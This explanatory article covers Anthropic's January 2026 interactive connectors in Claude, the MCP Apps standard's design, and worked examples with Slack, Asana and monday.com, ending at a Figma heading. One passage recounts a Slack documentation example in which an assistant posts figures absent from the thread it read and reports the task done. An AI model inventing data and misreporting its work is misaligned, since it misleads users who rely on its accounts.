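# Slack, Figma, Canva and other interactive apps inside Claude: the January 2026 launch

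## What Anthropic launched on 26 January 2026

Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Users type requests into a chat window, and a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, writes the replies. On 26 January 2026, Anthropic began letting users open other companies' work software inside that window. Nine services took part on the first day. Users could open a task board from Asana, a project-management service, during a conversation and tick off tasks on it. They could also edit a draft message for Slack, a workplace chat service, and send it from the same window.

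Anthropic now calls these apps "interactive connectors". Simpler connectors had existed for most of a year before the January launch, which is hard to understand without knowing about them.

### Connectors before the launch

A language model can't access a company's files, messages or task lists on its own. Anthropic uses the term "connector" for a link that lets Claude look things up in an outside service and take actions there. Anthropic introduced these links in beta in May 2025 under the name Integrations, according to Nana Bianca's *Anthropic lets users connect more apps to Claude*. By July 2025 users could pick them from a directory, which Anthropic described in *Browsing and Connecting to Tools from the Directory* as a "curated collection of recommended tools". Connectors to web services required a paid plan at that time.

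Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Late in 2025 the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, as 9to5Mac noted in *You can now use apps like Slack, Figma, and Canva*. Without a shared standard, each pairing of an AI application with a tool needs its own custom link, which Anthropic calls the "M×N integration problem", according to Techzine's *Claude becomes a unified interface for workplace apps*. Five applications and nine tools, for example, would need forty-five links. With a shared standard, each of the fourteen products needs only one integration.

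MCP calls an AI application, such as Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, a host. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool's functions and data to hosts, and the tool's maker usually runs it. A tool call is a request to run one of those functions. It gives the function's name and the values to use in a fixed structure, so the server can carry out the request without interpreting a sentence.

Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* gives the example of a user who has connected Linear, a service that software teams use to track bugs and other jobs, and types "Create a new issue for the login bug". The model selects the matching function from those that Linear's server offers and fills in the details. Claude sends the tool call, and the server creates the issue in the user's Linear account and returns a result. The model uses the result to write a short confirmation for the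 user. Techzine described this older arrangement as "a one-time API call working in the background" (an API is the set of commands that one program accepts from another). The user had to go to Linear to see the new issue.

Users have always been able to get connectors from outside the directory. They can give Claude the address of any remote MCP server, including one they built, though Anthropic warns in *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* that it has not verified these services. Claude connects to the servers from Anthropic's cloud, not the user's computer, so it can't reach a server behind a company firewall unless the firewall allows the connection.

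### The nine apps and their terms

Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026) is the announcement itself. It lists the following apps and uses.

| App | What the service is for | What a user could do with it in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Analysing how people use a product | Build charts and adjust their parameters |
| Asana | Managing projects | Turn a chat into projects, tasks and timelines |
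| Box | Storing files | Search for files, preview documents, ask about their contents |
| Canva | Graphic design | Outline a presentation, then change its branding and design |
| Clay | Sales research | Look up companies, find contacts, draft messages to them |
| Figma | Interface design | Turn text and images into diagrams in FigJam, Figma's whiteboard |
| Hex | Data analysis | Ask questions of data and get interactive charts and tables |
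| monday.com | Managing work | Run projects, update boards, assign tasks |
| Slack | Workplace messaging | Search conversations, draft and format messages, review them before posting |

Some outlets counted ten apps, including IBTimes UK, whose *Claude's MCP Apps Update Reveals Live Slack, Figma and Canva* (2026) names only nine. The tenth is probably Salesforce, the business-software company that owns Slack, whose app Anthropic announced as "coming soon". The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude* counted nine integrations at launch and reported that Salesforce would add its Agentforce, Data 360 and Customer 360 products later.

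The list leaned towards project management, design and data. VentureBeat's *Anthropic embeds Slack, Figma and Asana inside Claude* pointed out that it included neither Microsoft 365 nor Google Workspace, which dominate corporate offices. A company that did most of its work in Word or Google Docs therefore got little from the January launch. Ordinary connectors covered part of the gap. 9to5Mac listed the Google Workspace apps among those that Claude could connect to in February.

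At launch, the apps worked on the web and in Claude's desktop program for subscribers to the individual Pro and Max plans and the organisational Team and Enterprise plans. MacRumors' *Claude AI Now Lets You Use Slack, Figma, and Canva*, The Decoder and Techzine all report these terms. Free accounts had no access, and Anthropic did not mention phones. Sean Strong, Anthropic's product manager for the feature, told VentureBeat that connectors needed a paid plan but that "there is no additional charge associated with using connectors". This applies only to Anthropic's charges, and the user also needs an account with Slack, Canva or the relevant service, on that company's terms, because each app works through what Storyboard18 called "a logged-in instance of the service".

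Anthropic planned to add support later for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it had released as a research preview two weeks earlier. Cowork could already use a person's existing connectors, as Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains, but it did not yet have the apps' interactive interfaces.

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic opened connectors to people without a subscription. In *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026), MacRumors linked the change to OpenAI's decision two days earlier to start putting advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. MacRumors named Slack, Canva and Figma among the connectors that free users gained but did not mention their interfaces. The interactive versions probably became free on the same day. Free users' usage limits apparently did not change. Interactive apps came to iOS and Android on 25 March 2026,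 according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. They now work in Cowork too, but Anthropic has not published the date when this began.

Anthropic has edited the announcement since launch and changed the terms, though the post still carries the date of 26 January. Anthropic now offers the feature on mobile as well as web and desktop, to free accounts and Ultra plan subscribers, and in Cowork. It also now calls the apps "interactive connectors", where reporters in January wrote of "interactive tools" or "interactive apps". The press reports of 26 and 27 January are the better record of the launch-day terms.

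### A first session

The following steps come from Anthropic's current help pages, chiefly *Use interactive connectors in Claude*. A user who wants her Asana projects in Claude opens the Connectors Directory from the "+" button beside the chat box and looks for entries with an "Interactive" badge. She selects Asana, reads what the connector can view and change, and clicks "Connect". Asana then asks her to sign in and grant Claude access to her account.

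That grant gives Claude the same rights she has in Asana, so it cannot open a project that her colleagues keep closed to her. The interface needs no second permission and is on by default once she has enabled the connector.

On a Team or Enterprise account, an owner has to enable the connector for the organisation before employees can use it. Each employee then normally signs in separately. The owner can also limit what the connector does for everyone by setting a type of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, an owner could let Claude read the company's Asana tasks but not change them.

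Back in the chat, our user switches Asana on for the conversation and asks how her project stands. Claude shows an app's interface when the question calls for one, so her Asana board opens below her message without her asking for it. Small items, such as a status update or a message ready to send, appear as compact cards in the conversation. A detailed project view or a long document can fill the screen, with the chat box still available underneath.

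She can now check off a task, change a status, filter the list or open a section directly on the board. She can also type what she wants, and the model makes the change through a tool call, much as it would with an ordinary connector. The model can take only the actions that Asana's developers have provided. Before an action goes ahead, she may see a consent prompt, which Strong told VentureBeat helps users decide whether they want to take the action. VentureBeat observed that this design puts a good deal of responsibility on the user. Anthropic does not support purchases in the views that open in a chat.

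### What the interface added

Anthropic said it built the feature so that people could "see what's happening and collaborate in real time" while Claude works in their tools. The launch material also emphasises convenience. A video quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Apps to Claude* runs through Asana, Slack, Amplitude and Figma and ends with the words "without switching tabs". VentureBeat added a commercial reason that Anthropic did not give: the more of a company's work passes through Claude, the harder it becomes for the company to switch to a competitor. ChatGPT had already had similar apps since October 2025.

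The January launch let people view an app's content and change it by hand without leaving the chat. Connectors could already take actions in 2025, as the Linear example shows, and Salesforce presented the Slack app as an extension of MCP support that it had announced in October. ITdaily therefore overstated the change in *Anthropic integrates apps like Slack, Figma, and Canva into Claude* when it wrote that with the connections of 2025 "you still had to leave the chat conversation". The launch also gave Claude no new right to anyone's data, because an interactive connector has the same permissions as the plain one.

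Suppose a manager asks for the number of new customers each week. A connector that returns only text gives her the figures in a paragraph, and she has to ask again if she wants a longer period. Amplitude's interface gives her a chart on which she can change the period herself. An interface also helps with actions. If she types "mark the design task as done", the model has to infer which task she means and may pick the wrong one, but she can avoid that ambiguity by ticking the box beside the task. Using the interface directly is surely better for small corrections, and this may matter more in daily use than saving a browser tab. None of the launch reports measured either effect.

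An app's interface is also a separate layer on top of the connector, so an owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the tool calls that produce it and leave the rest of the connector running. Claude then goes back to reporting in text.

An app's view comes from the service's developer, whom Anthropic holds responsible for the content. The developer supplies it through MCP Apps, an extension of MCP that Anthropic announced on the same day as the nine apps. Any MCP server can use the extension and any AI product can support it, so an interface built for Claude can also work in other products. Since 12 March 2026, Claude has also been able to draw its own charts and diagrams in a reply, which are easy to confuse with an app's view. Claude makes these from scratch for each question, but if a connected service has a view that fits the request, Claude uses that instead.

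## How an app's interface gets into the chat: the MCP Apps standard

The task board that opens when a user asks Claude about an Asana project is a small web page from Asana's MCP server. The MCP Apps extension defines how a server offers such a page, how a host such as Claude displays it, and which messages the page and host exchange while the user works. The specification calls this embedded interface a "View" once it is on screen.

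### From MCP-UI to a shared standard

Before MCP Apps, an MCP server could send a host only text and structured data. A server could return the figures for a chart, but the host's developers had to write the code to draw it, and more code for every other kind of data. In November 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol gave this as a reason for a common standard.

By then two working solutions existed. Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had created MCP-UI, a community project with toolkits for sending an interface along with a tool's data. Its adopters included Shopify, Postman, Hugging Face and ElevenLabs. OpenAI had released the Apps SDK, an MCP-based toolkit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT. The two were incompatible. A developer who wanted the same interface in several products had to maintain a separate adapter for each, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*.

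On 21 November 2025, *MCP Apps* (Pidkuiko, Chafik and colleagues, 2025) announced a joint proposal to replace both designs with one. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), short for Specification Enhancement Proposal 1865, sets out the proposal's rules in full. Its nine authors were the two creators of MCP-UI; Olivier Chafik, Jerome Swannack and Anton Pidkuiko of Anthropic; Nick Cooper, Bryan Ashley and Alexi Christakis of OpenAI; and Jonathan Hefner. Their stated worry was fragmentation, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors, probably also expected to get more apps if tool makers had to build each one only once.

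The stable version of MCP Apps is dated 26 January 2026, the day the nine apps appeared in Claude. In its launch post, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project called MCP Apps the first official MCP extension. Extensions are optional, so hosts and servers can ignore them without breaking anything. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, among others, adopted MCP Apps at about the same time.

### One call from start to finish

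Suppose a shop runs an MCP server for its orders, and the owner types "Show me the orders for March" into Claude. The steps in this example follow the January specification.

Claude and the server first have to establish that both support MCP Apps. Under the January rules, the host (here, Claude) announces its support once, when it connects, by sending the extension's identifier, `io.modelcontextprotocol/ui`, and a list of the page types it can display. So far there is only one type, `text/html;profile=mcp-app`, which means an HTML page marked as an MCP app. If a developer forgets the marking, the tool runs without an error message but the user sees only text, according to MCP Community's *MCP Apps in Practice* (2026).

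The server then sends the host a list of its tools. The entry for the orders tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_orders",
  "description": "List the shop's orders for one month",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "month": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "_meta": {
    "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://orders/table" }
  }
}
```

Tools without an interface usually have the first three fields too. `inputSchema` lists what the model has to fill in, which here is a month. MCP Apps adds `_meta`, where `resourceUri` gives the address of the page that displays this tool's results. An address that begins with `ui://` identifies a page that the host can request from this server, not a website.

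The model picks `list_orders` and fills in March. The host sends the tool call to the server and gets the page ready at the same time. It may have fetched the HTML already, because the tool list includes the page's address. It displays the page in a sandboxed iframe, an embedded web page that the browser prevents from reading or changing the page around it. If the host is itself a web page, as Claude is in a browser, it must place the developer's page inside an intermediate page, which comes from a different web domain and relays messages between the developer's page and the host.

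Those messages travel through `postMessage`, a browser function for sending data between separate pages. They use JSON-RPC, the same format as MCP's other traffic. Each request contains the name of an operation, its input values, and a number for matching the reply to the request.

The embedded interface first sends `ui/initialize`, which lists the display modes it supports. The host replies with details such as the light or dark theme, the user's language and time zone, and the space available. The orders table can then appear in dark colours, with dates in the owner's usual format. The host must wait for the interface to confirm that it is ready before sending anything else. Otherwise, the orders could arrive before the page's code has started listening for them.

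The host now sends the tool's input, which contains the values the model filled in (in this case the month), and the tool's result, which contains whatever the server returned. The interface draws the table from the result. If someone cancels the call, the host has to report the cancellation instead.

Hosts can also pass the input to the interface while the model is still writing it. This helps when inputs are long. *Anthropic’s Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, the Agentic AI Foundation's write-up of a talk by Chafik and Pidkuiko, reports that they can exceed 10,000 tokens (units of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). In the talk, Pidkuiko showed a chart that grew as its data came in. The host closes any open brackets in the unfinished text so that the interface can read it, but the last item may still be incomplete, so developers should use these fragments only for a preview.

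The owner can now work with the table, and the developer decides what each click does. Sorting by price needs no request to the host, because the rows are already in the page. If she marks an order as shipped, the interface sends a `tools/call` request to the host, which forwards it to the shop's server and passes the result back without involving the model. A button marked "Draft a reply to this customer" could instead send `ui/message`, which adds a message to the conversation in the user's name and prompts the model to answer.

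A third request, `ui/update-model-context`, gives the model information without prompting an answer. The interface could use it to record that the owner has selected order 1047. If she then types "when did this one go out?", the model can tell which order she means. Developers can also combine this request with a message. In Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, a transcription app places a long transcript in the model context and then sends a short message asking for the key points.

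Whether the model "stays in the loop" with MCP Apps, as the launch post promised, depends on the developer. When the owner marks an order as shipped, the result goes to the interface, but the specification doesn't require the host to pass it to the model as well. Unless the interface also updates the model context, Claude may keep treating the order as unshipped.

The host can close a running interface at any time. It first sends `ui/resource-teardown` and should wait for a reply so the interface can save unfinished work.

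The shop's server never sends or receives messages that begin with `ui/`, according to *MCP Apps*, the Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python toolkit. A company that already has an MCP server can therefore add an interface by writing a page and naming it in a tool's metadata.

### What the model reads and what the user sees

A tool's result can have three parts. `content` normally holds text, `structuredContent` holds data in a fixed structure, and `_meta` holds technical details such as identifiers and timestamps. All three go to the embedded interface, but the specification and the account of the engineers' talk differ slightly on which parts the model reads.

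| Part of the result | In the orders example | Salomon and colleagues | AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | One sentence about March | For the model and for hosts that show only text | Goes to the model, so developers should keep it short |
| `structuredContent` | The rows of the table | For the interface, not added to the model context | The model may read it, but not if `content` is also present |
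| `_meta` | An identifier for this table | Not intended for the model | Never reaches the model |

The two versions conflict only when a result has no `content`. Salomon and colleagues require every tool to return meaningful `content` even when an interface is available, so a server that follows the specification never sends such a result. If a developer omits the text, perhaps because the table seems to make it unnecessary, the model may read all the rows. The specification also lists these destinations under "best practices", not strict requirements. `structuredContent` is therefore a poor place for anything the model must not read.

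Developers can also hide whole tools from the model. By default, both the model and the interface can call a tool. If its metadata contains `"visibility": ["app"]`, only the interface can call it, and the host must leave it out of the list of tools it gives the model. This suits refresh buttons and page controls, which the model doesn't need. In one official example, a system monitor's interface calls a hidden tool at regular intervals to keep its display current. The reverse setting, `["model"]`, lets only the model call the tool, and the host must reject any call from the interface.

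Separating the data from the text can save a lot of tokens. Suppose the shop had 200 orders in March and each row of the table takes 25 tokens. To write out the table, the model has to read the rows, which takes about 5,000 tokens, and then produce 200 × 25 = 5,000 more. If the owner then wants the orders sorted by price, the model has to write another 5,000.

With an interface, the server puts the rows in `structuredContent` and a line such as "Showing 200 orders for March, 11 of them not yet shipped" in `content`. The model reads only that line, perhaps 15 tokens, and the user can sort the table without using any more. Chafik and Pidkuiko made this kind of saving their main argument for MCP Apps, though the write-up of their talk gives no measurements. The comparison also somewhat overstates the saving, because a user who wanted only the total would not have needed all 200 rows in text.

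The drawback of this saving is that the model has only one line about the orders, so it can't identify which customer bought the most unless it calls a tool again or the interface passes it the rows. A developer therefore has to guess which facts users will ask about and put those in the summary.

The engineers' own PDF viewer deals with this problem by telling the model only what the user is looking at. When it opens a document, the text for the model can be a single line with the title. The viewer loads the file's contents through a hidden tool, which keeps them out of the model's context. Because some hosts limit the size of a tool's response, the file loads in pieces of up to 500 kilobytes, so a file of three million bytes takes six calls.

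Each time the user turns a page or selects something, the viewer sends the host a screenshot and the page number as an update to the model context. Each update replaces the previous one, and the host holds the latest until the user next types. If a user flips through 100 pages and then asks "what does this clause mean?", the model receives one screenshot, of the current page. If she types nothing, the 100 pages use no tokens, according to AAIF.

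This works well for questions about the current page, but not for questions about something the user saw twenty pages earlier, because later updates have replaced that view.

### Hosts that show only text

Many AI products can't display embedded interfaces, so tools that have one must also work without it. The Python guide uses a tool that gives the time as an example. If the host supports MCP Apps, the tool returns only the time, which the page displays as a clock. Otherwise, it returns a sentence with "The time is" followed by the time. The guide warns developers never to return a placeholder such as "[Rendered UI]" as the only text, because the model and every text-only host would get nothing useful.

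The specification recommends that servers check whether the host supports interfaces before offering tools that use them, but in practice they may not. In a local test in October 2026, MCP Community found that a server built with the official Python toolkit sent the same tool list, including page addresses, whether or not the host had announced support. Hosts without support therefore have to rely on the text in the tool's result.

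The same article includes a script that checks a server for common mistakes. In the author's test on seven versions of a small clock server, the script flagged the five that had a deliberate fault, such as a missing page or an empty text result, and passed the other two. The script never displays a page, so a developer still has to try the app in each host.

### The main design choices

A developer could instead build an ordinary website and have the model post a link to it. *MCP Apps*, the Model Context Protocol's official documentation, says this is sometimes simpler. But it also says that embedding the page saves the user from changing tabs and lets the page use the MCP server's existing tools and login, while a separate site would need its own.

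SEP-1865 embeds the app's page and also changes when the host receives it. MCP-UI servers put the page inside each tool result, which was convenient for developers, but the host got the page only when it had to display it. Under MCP Apps, the server declares its pages in advance, so the host can fetch a page early, keep a copy, and inspect the code before it runs. The host can also use the same orders page for March and April, with only the rows changing.

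The authors also considered a compromise, in which servers would declare pages in advance but name the right one only in each result. They put this off because hosts would have had less opportunity to prepare. Under the rule they chose, developers can't easily send a new page designed for one particular answer, so any variation has to come from the data and from code already in the page.

They also restricted the first version to HTML. MCP-UI had supported two other formats, including a plain link to an outside web page. Links would have been the easiest option for many companies, which could have shown their existing web apps inside the chat. They postponed links because the model could have seen little of what such a page contained, the host couldn't have taken screenshots of it, and nobody could have reviewed it properly beforehand. HTML works in every browser, and browsers already have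 ways to isolate it.

Despite the restriction, a server can list outside domains whose pages may appear inside its own, so a developer could write a nearly empty page that loads an existing web app. The host can block this.

MCP Apps uses MCP's existing format for messages between the interface and the host, instead of MCP-UI's own. Its designers chose this format so that developers could use familiar toolkits and hosts could log an interface's requests in a standard form. They rejected a ready-made set of commands inside every page because each host would have had to insert its own code. The documentation describes the result as a "dialect of MCP", in which a few messages, such as `tools/call`, are the same and most are new.

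The MCP Apps standard leaves most decisions about appearance to developers. A host can supply its colours, fonts and borders, and the interface can adopt them. The standard omits spacing because changing it can break a layout, and its designers rejected a full set of shared buttons and menus as too prescriptive. An app can therefore match Claude's colours and fonts while keeping its own layout.

### Limits

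The January version has no built-in way to save an interface's state. If the shop owner filters her table to unshipped orders and returns to the conversation a week later, the filter may be gone. Chafik and Pidkuiko described two workarounds. The page can store its state in the browser, under an identifier that the server puts in `_meta`, but the host may clear this storage, and the state isn't available on the user's other devices. Or the server can keep the state and offer tools for saving and loading it. This takes more work but is better for anything the user put effort into, such as notes on a document.

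The engineers also advise developers to fetch private data through tool calls, because the host already handles the login for those. If a developer instead sent the interface an access token (a digital pass to the user's account) as part of a tool's result, the token would expire, and a user who reopened the chat after three weeks would find a broken page.

A tool result also can't open several interfaces at once, and two interfaces in the same conversation can't communicate directly. The engineers said some apps have to check their server repeatedly for changes the model has made. They expected a later version to let the host send such changes straight to the interface.

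### The July 2026 revision of MCP

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a new version of MCP, the largest revision since the protocol's launch. MCP Apps now has its own version numbers, so it can change without a new release of the core protocol. In November 2026 the front page of the official code repository, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*, still listed the January text as the stable specification. The messages between interface and host also stayed the same, and interfaces built with the new toolkit work in hosts that use the old one.

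The larger change is that the host and server no longer begin with an introductory exchange, and the server can no longer assign a session number. When it did, the host had to include that number in every later request, which tied the host to one machine and was awkward for companies that spread their traffic over many. Each request now carries the host's details, including its support for MCP Apps, so any of the company's machines can answer it, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post explains. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can issue an identifier for the model to include next time.

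The `ui/initialize` exchange survives, because it takes place between the interface and the host and doesn't involve the server.

Two smaller changes affect people who build interfaces. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, `structuredContent` can now be any JSON value, not just an object with named fields, so the shop's server could send its 200 rows as a plain list. Servers can also set how long a host may keep its copy of a page. A long period makes the app open faster, but if the developer fixes a faulty page, some users may keep seeing the old one until the period ends.

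Anthropic announced on the day of the release that it would add support to its products gradually. Its directory listed more than 950 MCP servers by then, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), but the company did not say how many included an interface.

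## Slack, Asana and monday.com: messages and projects

Most of what people do in Slack, Asana and monday.com reaches their colleagues. A wrong chart in a private chat does little harm, but a message sent to the wrong Slack channel may be read within seconds, and a task assigned to the wrong person may sit undone until its deadline. For these three apps, the interface is probably most useful for checking an action before Claude takes it. The apps differ in how much of the work users can check this way.

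### Slack: finding a conversation and writing to it

Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2025) explains that a connector released in October 2025 let Claude search a company's Slack channels, direct messages and shared files for context. Only Team and Enterprise customers could use it at first. Pro and Max subscribers got it on 26 January 2026, the day the apps launched.

The launch added a message composer. The Letter Two's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to summarize a channel's discussion of an incident. Claude searches Slack and puts its summary in an editable draft, which the user corrects and clicks to send.

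However, a preview can't show what the search missed. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes Slack's search interface for outside programs, which Slack's MCP server also appears to use. If a query is phrased as a question and the company's plan includes Slack AI Search, Slack looks for messages on the same topic. Otherwise it matches words, so a search for "plan" finds "planning", but a search for "revenue" doesn't find a message about "profit". Claude's summary may therefore leave out the most important message.

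Claude can also post messages without the composer. Slack lists drafting and sending as separate functions of its server, and Anthropic's connector directory page for the app, *Slack*, names a tool for sending but none for drafting. Asking for a draft is safer, because when Claude sends a message directly, the user's only check is the consent prompt, which may not appear if she has set that action to "Always allow".

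The server can also schedule messages, read whole threads and write canvases, which are Slack's shared documents. In May 2026, Slack added tools for emoji reactions, new channels, member lists and reading files (Slack, 2026). The server currently has no tool for editing or deleting messages, so users have to open Slack to fix a mistake in a sent message.

### Slack's terms for AI access

A Slack developer policy that took effect in December 2024 banned outside companies from using customers' messages to train a large language model "under any circumstances" (Slack, 2024).

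Stricter terms followed on 29 May 2025, applying at once to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Companies that sell apps built on Slack must now distribute them through Slack's marketplace, where Slack reviews them. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) also announced that apps distributed elsewhere would be newly limited to one request for message history a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a channel with 100,000 messages takes more than four and a half days. Marketplace apps kept their higher limits, and the new limit doesn't apply to apps that a company builds for its own use.

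National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarised the new terms as banning bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and use of the data in large language models. Slack's search guide still recommends supplying messages to a model as context. A model can therefore read messages to answer a user's question, but developers can't train on the search results or keep copies of them.

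Glean, which sells AI search across a company's applications, had let customers search their Slack messages and build analytical tools on them. It objected to the new terms, telling customers that they would limit results to "the scope and quality of Slack's search technology". Salesforce, Slack's owner, cited privacy and security, while many in the industry suspected that it wanted the data for its own AI products, according to the National Law Review. Both explanations are plausible, since the terms leave fewer copies of the data to steal but also make competitors depend on Slack's search.

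Claude's connector fits these terms because it queries Slack when the user asks for something. Slack built its MCP server in close collaboration with Anthropic, and Claude had access before Slack (2026) announced the server's release to developers on 17 February. Public channels, private channels and direct messages have separate permissions, and the user has to consent to the private ones. Administrators approve each AI product and can check its activity in an audit log.

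Slack tells developers not to store or copy anything they retrieve through the search interface, but a Claude conversation that quotes Slack messages presumably stays in the user's chat history. It is unclear how the rule applies in that case. In October 2025, Slack added wording on temporary caching and on storage required by law, which probably answers only part of the question (Slack, 2025).

### Asana: previewing a project

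An Asana user can upload documents or talk through an idea with Claude and then ask for a project. In Asana's example, Claude drafts a plan from planning documents for a customer initiative. The plan appears in the chat in Asana's own design. The user reviews it, asks for changes and clicks "Create project", and can then work on the project with colleagues in Asana.

That button may not have worked the same way at launch. In the launch-day version of the same post, Asana called it "View in Asana", so the project may already have existed when the user reviewed it. Single tasks did require confirmation early on. In *I used Claude for work and it completely changed my workflow*, a hands-on article Tom's Guide published soon after the launch, the journalist had to click "create task" before Claude added anything.

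Changes to existing work may get less checking than new work. Asana's page in Anthropic's directory lists `create_project_preview` and `create_task_preview`, but the tool for changing a task is `update_task`, with no "preview" in its name. Tool names don't prove what appears on the screen, but a user who asks Claude to reassign Priya's tasks to Sam will probably see a consent prompt at most, not a full preview.

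Anthropic's help pages describe ticking off tasks directly on the board. Asana's guides don't mention this, though they cover creating and assigning tasks and checking the status of projects and portfolios (groups of related projects). A user who can't find a checkbox can ask Claude to mark the task as complete.

Asana offers the app on all its plans, including the basic Personal one, but companies on its Starter plan may have trouble using it with Claude team accounts. An administrator has to approve the app for the whole organisation, and Starter doesn't include the controls for doing so. Some views still need the full product. For example, Asana's sample prompt for seeing a project's whole timeline has the user ask Claude to show the project in Asana.

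### monday.com: boards, progress and assignments

monday.com organises work in boards, which are tables with a row for each item and columns for details such as its status, owner and due date. Lavi, in *From Prompts to Clicks*, describes how the company's engineers brought parts of these boards into chat. A user asks how a project is going and gets a "battery", a bar divided into coloured segments by status. In Lavi's sample data, 12 of 20 items are done, 5 are in progress and 3 are stuck. The user clicks "Stuck" to see those three in a table, then clicks one for its details.

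The user can also ask Claude to find owners for unassigned items. If she has connected her email and calendar, Claude can use them to work out who is free. It then suggests a person for each item, and she confirms with a click. She still has to judge the suggestions, since someone with a gap in their calendar may not have time or know the work.

It is unclear which of these panels Claude now shows. monday.com's *Enabling monday UI Components in ChatGPT* describes four: a table, a chart, the battery and the assignment panel. The company lists the same four in *monday MCP available tools* but warns that some work only in certain AI products. The app's current page in Anthropic's directory, *monday.com*, lists none of them. Lavi, writing days after the January launch, used the battery as an example for both ChatGPT and Claude.

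The model can change far more than the panels display. It can create boards and items, change owners and dates, post comments, send notifications and write documents. The `all_monday_api` tool can run any operation that monday.com offers to outside programs, as long as the user has permission to perform it.

An action set to "Always allow" may go ahead without a prompt, although Noori assures readers in *How to use the monday MCP with Claude* that Claude shows each change before making it. Noori's other precautions are useful. Users can try new requests on a practice board first, and the activity log records what changed, when, and through whose connection. These precautions matter most for bulk requests. One of Noori's sample prompts reassigns everything John owns on a board to Alice, so a misunderstanding would affect all his items.

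Lavi also reports that when the engineers offered one tool for fetching a board's data and another for displaying it, the model chose between them inconsistently. They first added instructions in capital letters to the tool descriptions, but found it cleaner to have one tool return both the data and the display. They also told the model to show the table again after adding a comment to an item, so that users could see whether it had worked, though only after any mistake had been made.

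Lavi argued that the full product would load slowly in a chat and divide the user's attention, and recommended linking to the full application instead. Fuller monday.com and Asana views still came to Claude in November 2026.

### From meeting notes to a plan and a message

Suppose Dana is running a website relaunch and has these meeting notes: "Sam to test the payment page by Friday. Priya to finish the homepage text by the 10th. Launch on the 17th if both are done. Tell the team." She switches on Asana and Slack, pastes in the notes, and asks Claude for an Asana project with owners and dates, then a draft Slack message.

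Claude first has to match the names in the notes to Asana accounts. The company employs two Sams. Dana means Sam Ortiz, who tests software, but Claude picks Sam Lee, a designer. Claude then prepares the project preview, but Asana hasn't created any tasks yet.

Dana reads the preview and sees that the payment task is assigned to the wrong Sam. She types a correction, checks the new version and clicks "Create project", which is her first confirmation. Asana then creates the project and its tasks, and her colleagues can see their assignments.

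Next, Claude looks for the team's Slack channel and drafts a message with the two deadlines and the launch date, which opens in the composer. Dana notices that the message promises a launch on the 17th, although in the notes, that date depended on both tasks. She adds the condition, checks that the message is going to the team's channel and not the similarly named one that clients can read, and gives her second confirmation by sending it.

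| Mistake | Where Dana could find it | What happens if she misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Sam | Owner's name in the Asana preview | The tester never learns about the task |
| Wrong Friday | Due date in the Asana preview | The test happens a week late |
| Missing task | Only by comparing the preview with her notes | Nobody does the work |
| Wrong channel | Destination of the Slack draft | Clients read an internal message |
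| Launch stated as certain | Text of the Slack draft | The team plans around a date that may change |

Claude may base the Slack message on the Asana project, so if Dana approves a wrong date in the plan, the message will probably repeat it. Comparing the two would not reveal the error, so she should check both against the notes.

Dana could make a similar request with monday.com. Noori gives a sample prompt that turns standup notes into items with owners and dates. The monday.com tool lists don't include a preview of a whole project, so Dana would have to rely on consent prompts or ask Claude to write out the plan before it creates anything.

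Previews become more important as plans get longer. If Claude assigned each task correctly 95 per cent of the time, an illustrative figure, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all the owners right in about 90 per cent of two-task plans but only about 36 per cent of twenty-task plans (0.95²⁰). People are also more likely to skim longer plans, and one click approves every task.

Slack's documentation covers a similar mix-up over names. In its example, a search for "Jason" finds two people, and the assistant asks the user which one she means. Slack also advises developers to let users confirm before sending anything to a person or channel found by a search.

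The same example from Slack ends with a mistake that the user could have caught in a preview. The user asks, in slightly unclear words, for "a query" in a thread to get the latest third-quarter figures. The assistant instead posts figures, including revenue of $2.4 million, that don't appear in the thread it retrieved, and then reports that it has sent them.

### Hands-on tests and time savings

The Tom's Guide article is a short walkthrough of one successful request. Christoph Schwaiger asked Claude to add a San Diego guest lecture to an Asana list of talks, checked the details and confirmed. The article describes the apps as extremely fast but gives no timings and reports no failures. Adding one task is also a weak test of speed, since typing it directly into Asana doesn't take long either.

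The companies' own claims are no more precise. Asana writes "So much time saved" in its post, and Noori calls turning meeting notes into items one of the biggest time-savers, but neither gives a figure. Lavi's team found that typing a request for the stuck items felt slower than clicking on them, but the team was judging its own product. A proper comparison would have to include the time users spend checking previews and correcting mistakes, as well as the time Claude takes to write the plan.

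## Figma, Canva and Box: diagrams, presentations and documents

Users can keep a diagram or slide deck in their own account until they have checked it, so Figma, Canva and Box carry less risk of an embarrassing mistake than the messaging and project apps. However, the files are harder to keep track of, because each company stores its own and Claude transfers information between them by reading it in one app and writing it in another.

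### Figma: diagrams in FigJam

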